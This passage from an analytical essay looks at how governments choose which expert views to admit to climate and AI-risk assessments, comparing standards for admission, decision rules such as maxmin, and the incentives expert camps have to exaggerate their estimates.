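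Another complaint is about the panel's financial ties. Ahmed (2026), in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties*, reports that the panel has close ties to donors who financed the AI companies it assesses, and that the UN has acknowledged conflicts of interest. Such ties could bias a member in either direction, since a donor might have invested in an AI company to make a profit or because of worries about the technology. The ties are a good reason for disclosure, but they don't show which findings, if any, would have been different without them.

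The panel released its preliminary report in July 2026. Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) names Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa as co-chairs, so Bengio leads both international assessments. Treating agreement between them as agreement between two independent bodies would be the same mistake as counting two climate models from a single centre as unrelated.

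### Four standards for admission

A gatekeeper can make two mistakes: admitting a view that has no evidence behind it, and excluding a minority that is right.

Competence is the obvious standard, but a minister who needs experts usually can't judge their competence directly. In 2001 the philosopher Alvin Goldman listed five kinds of evidence a novice can use to choose between rival experts: the arguments the experts give, how many other experts agree with them, appraisals by people who can judge their expertise, the experts' interests and biases, and their track records.

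Goldman warned that the number of supporters can mislead. Suppose a novice starts with no opinion on a yes-or-no question and consults an expert who is right 80 per cent of the time. After hearing her answer, the novice should be 80 per cent confident in it. If ten followers repeat whatever she says, he should still be 80 per cent confident, because they would have agreed with her even if she were wrong. A second, equally reliable expert who independently reached the same answer would raise his confidence to 94 per cent.

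Where they exist, track records are the best of Goldman's tests. A novice who can't follow an astronomer's calculations can still see whether the eclipse arrives on the predicted day. The test works badly for a catastrophe that nobody has observed, and it can exclude newcomers. In 1983 an Australian medical society turned down a paper by Barry Marshall, a trainee who had found evidence with Robin Warren that bacteria were involved in stomach ulcers. The two won a Nobel Prize in 2005. A gatekeeper would have excluded their view by looking only at seniority and agreement among specialists, but might have admitted it after examining their biopsies.

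Requiring a balance of viewpoints gives such people a better chance. It also makes sense if experts have agendas. In 2001 the economists Vijay Krishna and John Morgan modelled a decision maker who consults two biased experts. Consulting both always helped her if their biases were opposed, but never if they were biased in the same direction. However, requiring balance can mean admitting an unsupported view merely because somebody holds it.

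The harm done by giving a seat to a view such as climate denial depends on the decision rule. In van der Ploeg and Rezai's study, giving deniers half the weight roughly halved the carbon price, but under maxmin they had no effect on it. A panel with equal numbers on each side is therefore most misleading when someone averages its answers. Under maxmin or minimax regret, balance requires only that each credible position appear once.

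A rule against conflicts of interest excludes people who stand to gain from the answer. The IPCC's policy distinguishes such conflicts from bias, so someone who holds a strong view but wouldn't personally profit from it has no conflict. By that standard, the five members of the Climate Working Group could all have passed. In AI, a strict rule would exclude company employees, who may be the first to see a dangerous result. A better rule would let them submit evidence and answer questions but not write the conclusions.

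The argument for democratic authorisation is that people who will live with a decision should have some control over how officials make it. Wright could appeal to this argument because he served an elected president, while the General Assembly's vote gave the UN panel a different kind of mandate. Voters and their representatives should decide how much risk to accept. But a vote isn't evidence about climate sensitivity or accident rates, so it can't make a model more plausible.

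| Standard | Does it keep out unsupported views? | Does it protect a minority that is right? |
|---|---|---|
| Competence and track record | Usually, if past questions resemble the present one | Poorly, if the minority is new or outcomes are unobservable |
| Balance of viewpoints | No, and it may require their admission | Yes, if someone recognises it as a distinct view |
| Freedom from conflicts | Only if the conflict produced the view | No, and it may exclude insiders |
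| Democratic authorisation | No | Only if the majority allows it |

Whoever decides which views to admit should use the standards for different jobs. Balance is most useful during the search for views, because it makes the searcher look beyond the people usually consulted. The choice of which views enter the set should then depend on the evidence. Conflict-of-interest rules should determine who writes the assessment, and an elected body should approve the procedure.

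### What a camp can gain by exaggerating

Experts who know how a government will use their answers may have a reason to misstate them. The table uses the policy from the previous section, which removes a tenth of the risk of an AI catastrophe. A concerned group puts that risk at 20 per cent and a sceptical group puts it at 0.12 per cent. Each cell gives the highest cost worth paying for the policy, as a percentage of the loss from the catastrophe.

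| What the groups do | Maxmin | Equal weights | Minimax regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both report honestly | 2.0% | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| The concerned group states 60% | 6.0% | 3.0% | 3.0% |
| The concerned group splits into factions at 60% and 15% | 6.0% | 2.5% | 3.0% |
| A second concerned group joins at 20% | 2.0% | 1.3% | 1.0% |
| The sceptics state 0% | 2.0% | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| Nine more sceptical groups join at 0.12% | 2.0% | 0.19% | 1.0% |

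Under maxmin, the concerned group gains by stating a more extreme figure. It gains as much if only a small faction splits off and states that figure. The small faction then determines the policy, while the larger one can keep its reputation for moderation. Under equal weights, either camp can also gain by sending more members.

The sceptics would gain almost nothing by understating the probability, because their estimate is already close to zero. If the government uses maxmin, they can instead try to change its decision by having the concerned group excluded or by claiming that the policy itself would be disastrous. A government that adopts maxmin should therefore expect arguments over whom to admit, and forecasts of terrible harm from regulation as well as from AI.

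No published study seems to have tested whether members of AI panels exaggerate. The risk is greater for them than for economic forecasters, because scoring can't discourage exaggeration. Under the common Brier score, a forecaster who believes 5 per cent but states 20 per cent raises her expected penalty by 0.15², or 0.0225, compared with stating her true belief. She will never receive that penalty if the question resolves in 2100, or resolves only through human extinction.

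Using the median instead of the average reduces the temptation to exaggerate. Suppose five camps put the probability at 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50 per cent, and each wants the official figure to match its own. The average is 17.2 per cent. The camp at 20 can raise the average to 20 by stating 34, but the median would stay at 10. In 1980 the economist Hervé Moulin showed that nobody can get a median she likes better by misstating her view, as long as each person prefers results closer to her own ideal. But a camp can still move the median by adding members, and the median discards the extreme views that maxmin is meant to protect against.

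A better way to protect maxmin from exaggeration is to admit explanations rather than numbers. A faction that raises its figure from 20 to 60 per cent would then have to give a mechanism or some evidence that the original group lacked. The theory of misspecification similarly reserves the set for models with a substantive motivation. Requiring an explanation makes exaggeration harder, though a clever camp can usually produce another mechanism.

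### Who chooses the gatekeeper?

Every answer so far moves the problem back a step. If a committee decides which models to admit, someone has to choose the committee, and that person could pick members who will admit the models she likes. Wright chose five authors, but he could have got much the same result by choosing a panel to select them.

Appointing several gatekeepers doesn't end the regress, because someone still has to choose the voting rule, and that choice can determine the policy. Suppose one gatekeeper would admit models A, B and C to the regulator's set, a second would admit A, B, C and D, and a third would admit only B and C. If one approval is enough, D enters and the regulator, using maxmin, restricts the activity. If a model needs two or three approvals, D stays out and the regulator permits the activity.

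Changing the voting rule also reduces one kind of mistake but increases the other. Suppose that each of two gatekeepers overlooks a well-founded minority view 30 per cent of the time and admits an unsupported one 20 per cent of the time, and that their errors are independent.

| Rule for admission | Wrongly excludes a sound minority | Wrongly admits an unsupported view |
|---|---|---|
| One gatekeeper | 30% | 20% |
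| Either of two can admit | 9% | 36% |
| Both must admit | 51% | 4% |

A low bar for admission suits a government that will later weight the models by evidence, because an unsupported view would then have little effect. A low bar is riskier under maxmin, which judges each policy by its lowest expected utility across the models, so a single unsupported view can determine which policy is chosen.

Even a perfectly public-spirited gatekeeper cannot avoid the problem by considering the consequences. Because D alone determines the maxmin advice, she would minimise the expected loss by admitting D only if she thinks its probability is above 32 per cent, which is also the threshold for a plain weighted average. She would then have made the decision using a single probability for D, so applying the maxmin rule afterwards would add nothing.

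Institutions stop the regress by dividing the selection into steps and giving them to people who answer to different authorities. Congress wrote the balance requirement, the US energy secretary chose the Climate Working Group, and a judge with no stake in the result could order the secretary to release the group's records. In the IPCC, governments elect the scientists who choose the authors, but the governments can't dictate whom those scientists choose. None of these arrangements guarantees a good set, but someone who wants to manipulate the set has to control more than one step.

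People who agree on a selection rule before they know which policy it will favour have less reason to skew it. A standing body that will assess many questions can do this more easily than a group assembled to support one proposal.

### Rules and disclosures that help

Fixing entry rules before anyone sees the estimates would stop an analyst from choosing a cut-off to exclude an inconvenient model. This safeguard works less well when everyone already knows what the candidates think. A gatekeeper could reduce this problem by drawing members at random from a pool of qualified people. But if 5 per cent of the pool holds a minority view, a random panel of 22 has a 32 per cent chance of missing it, and a panel of 40 has a 13 per cent chance. Reserving a few places for positions that the draw missed would be safer.

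The wording of a rule can also favour one side. The Climate Working Group's draft *CWG Proposal to Reform NCA Process* recommends that future National Climate Assessments "reject implausible or outlier scenarios". *Climate experts respond to the government's plan* (Climate.us, 2026) describes amendments to the 2023 assessment that the White House proposed in August 2026. They concern scenarios in which emissions increase greatly throughout the century. Many climate researchers also consider the highest of these scenarios unlikely, so the rule isn't absurd. But it would be even-handed only if it applied equally to implausibly low estimates of emissions and damage.

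Written reasons for exclusion make such unevenness easier to see. A list of the positions that reviewers considered, with the reason for leaving any of them out, would be more useful to the public than a letter to each of the more than 2,500 applicants the UN panel turned down. The public should also know who made the decisions. *Attorney General Bonta Opposes Trump Administration Interference on Climate Assessment, Supports Scientists*, from the California Attorney General's office, objects that the proposed amendment does not identify who prepared and reviewed it.

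Analysts can also report the advice that follows from each of several sets. For a policy that costs 1.5 per cent of the loss from an AI catastrophe, a maxmin analyst would advise the government to adopt it if the concerned group is in the set and to reject it if only the sceptics are. Forty individual members would give about 1.1 trillion possible sets, so in practice the analyst has to group members into camps. Five camps give only 31 sets, but the grouping is another choice she needs to explain.

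Naming the decisive members shows reviewers where to concentrate. In the regulator's problem, they should spend their time on D, because errors in B can hardly affect the maxmin advice. The test can fail if the set contains copies of a model. With two copies of D, removing either one leaves the other to determine the result, so neither appears decisive. Analysts should therefore remove whole families of models as well as single ones. They should also wait until the estimates are final before naming the decisive members, since an expert who learns that the decision depends on her may come under pressure or enjoy the power.

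Publishing results with and without each camp would also reduce the reward for exaggeration, because readers could see when a policy depended entirely on one camp's 60 per cent. The government would still have to act on one of the published sets, and the official who chose it would then be deciding which camps to admit.
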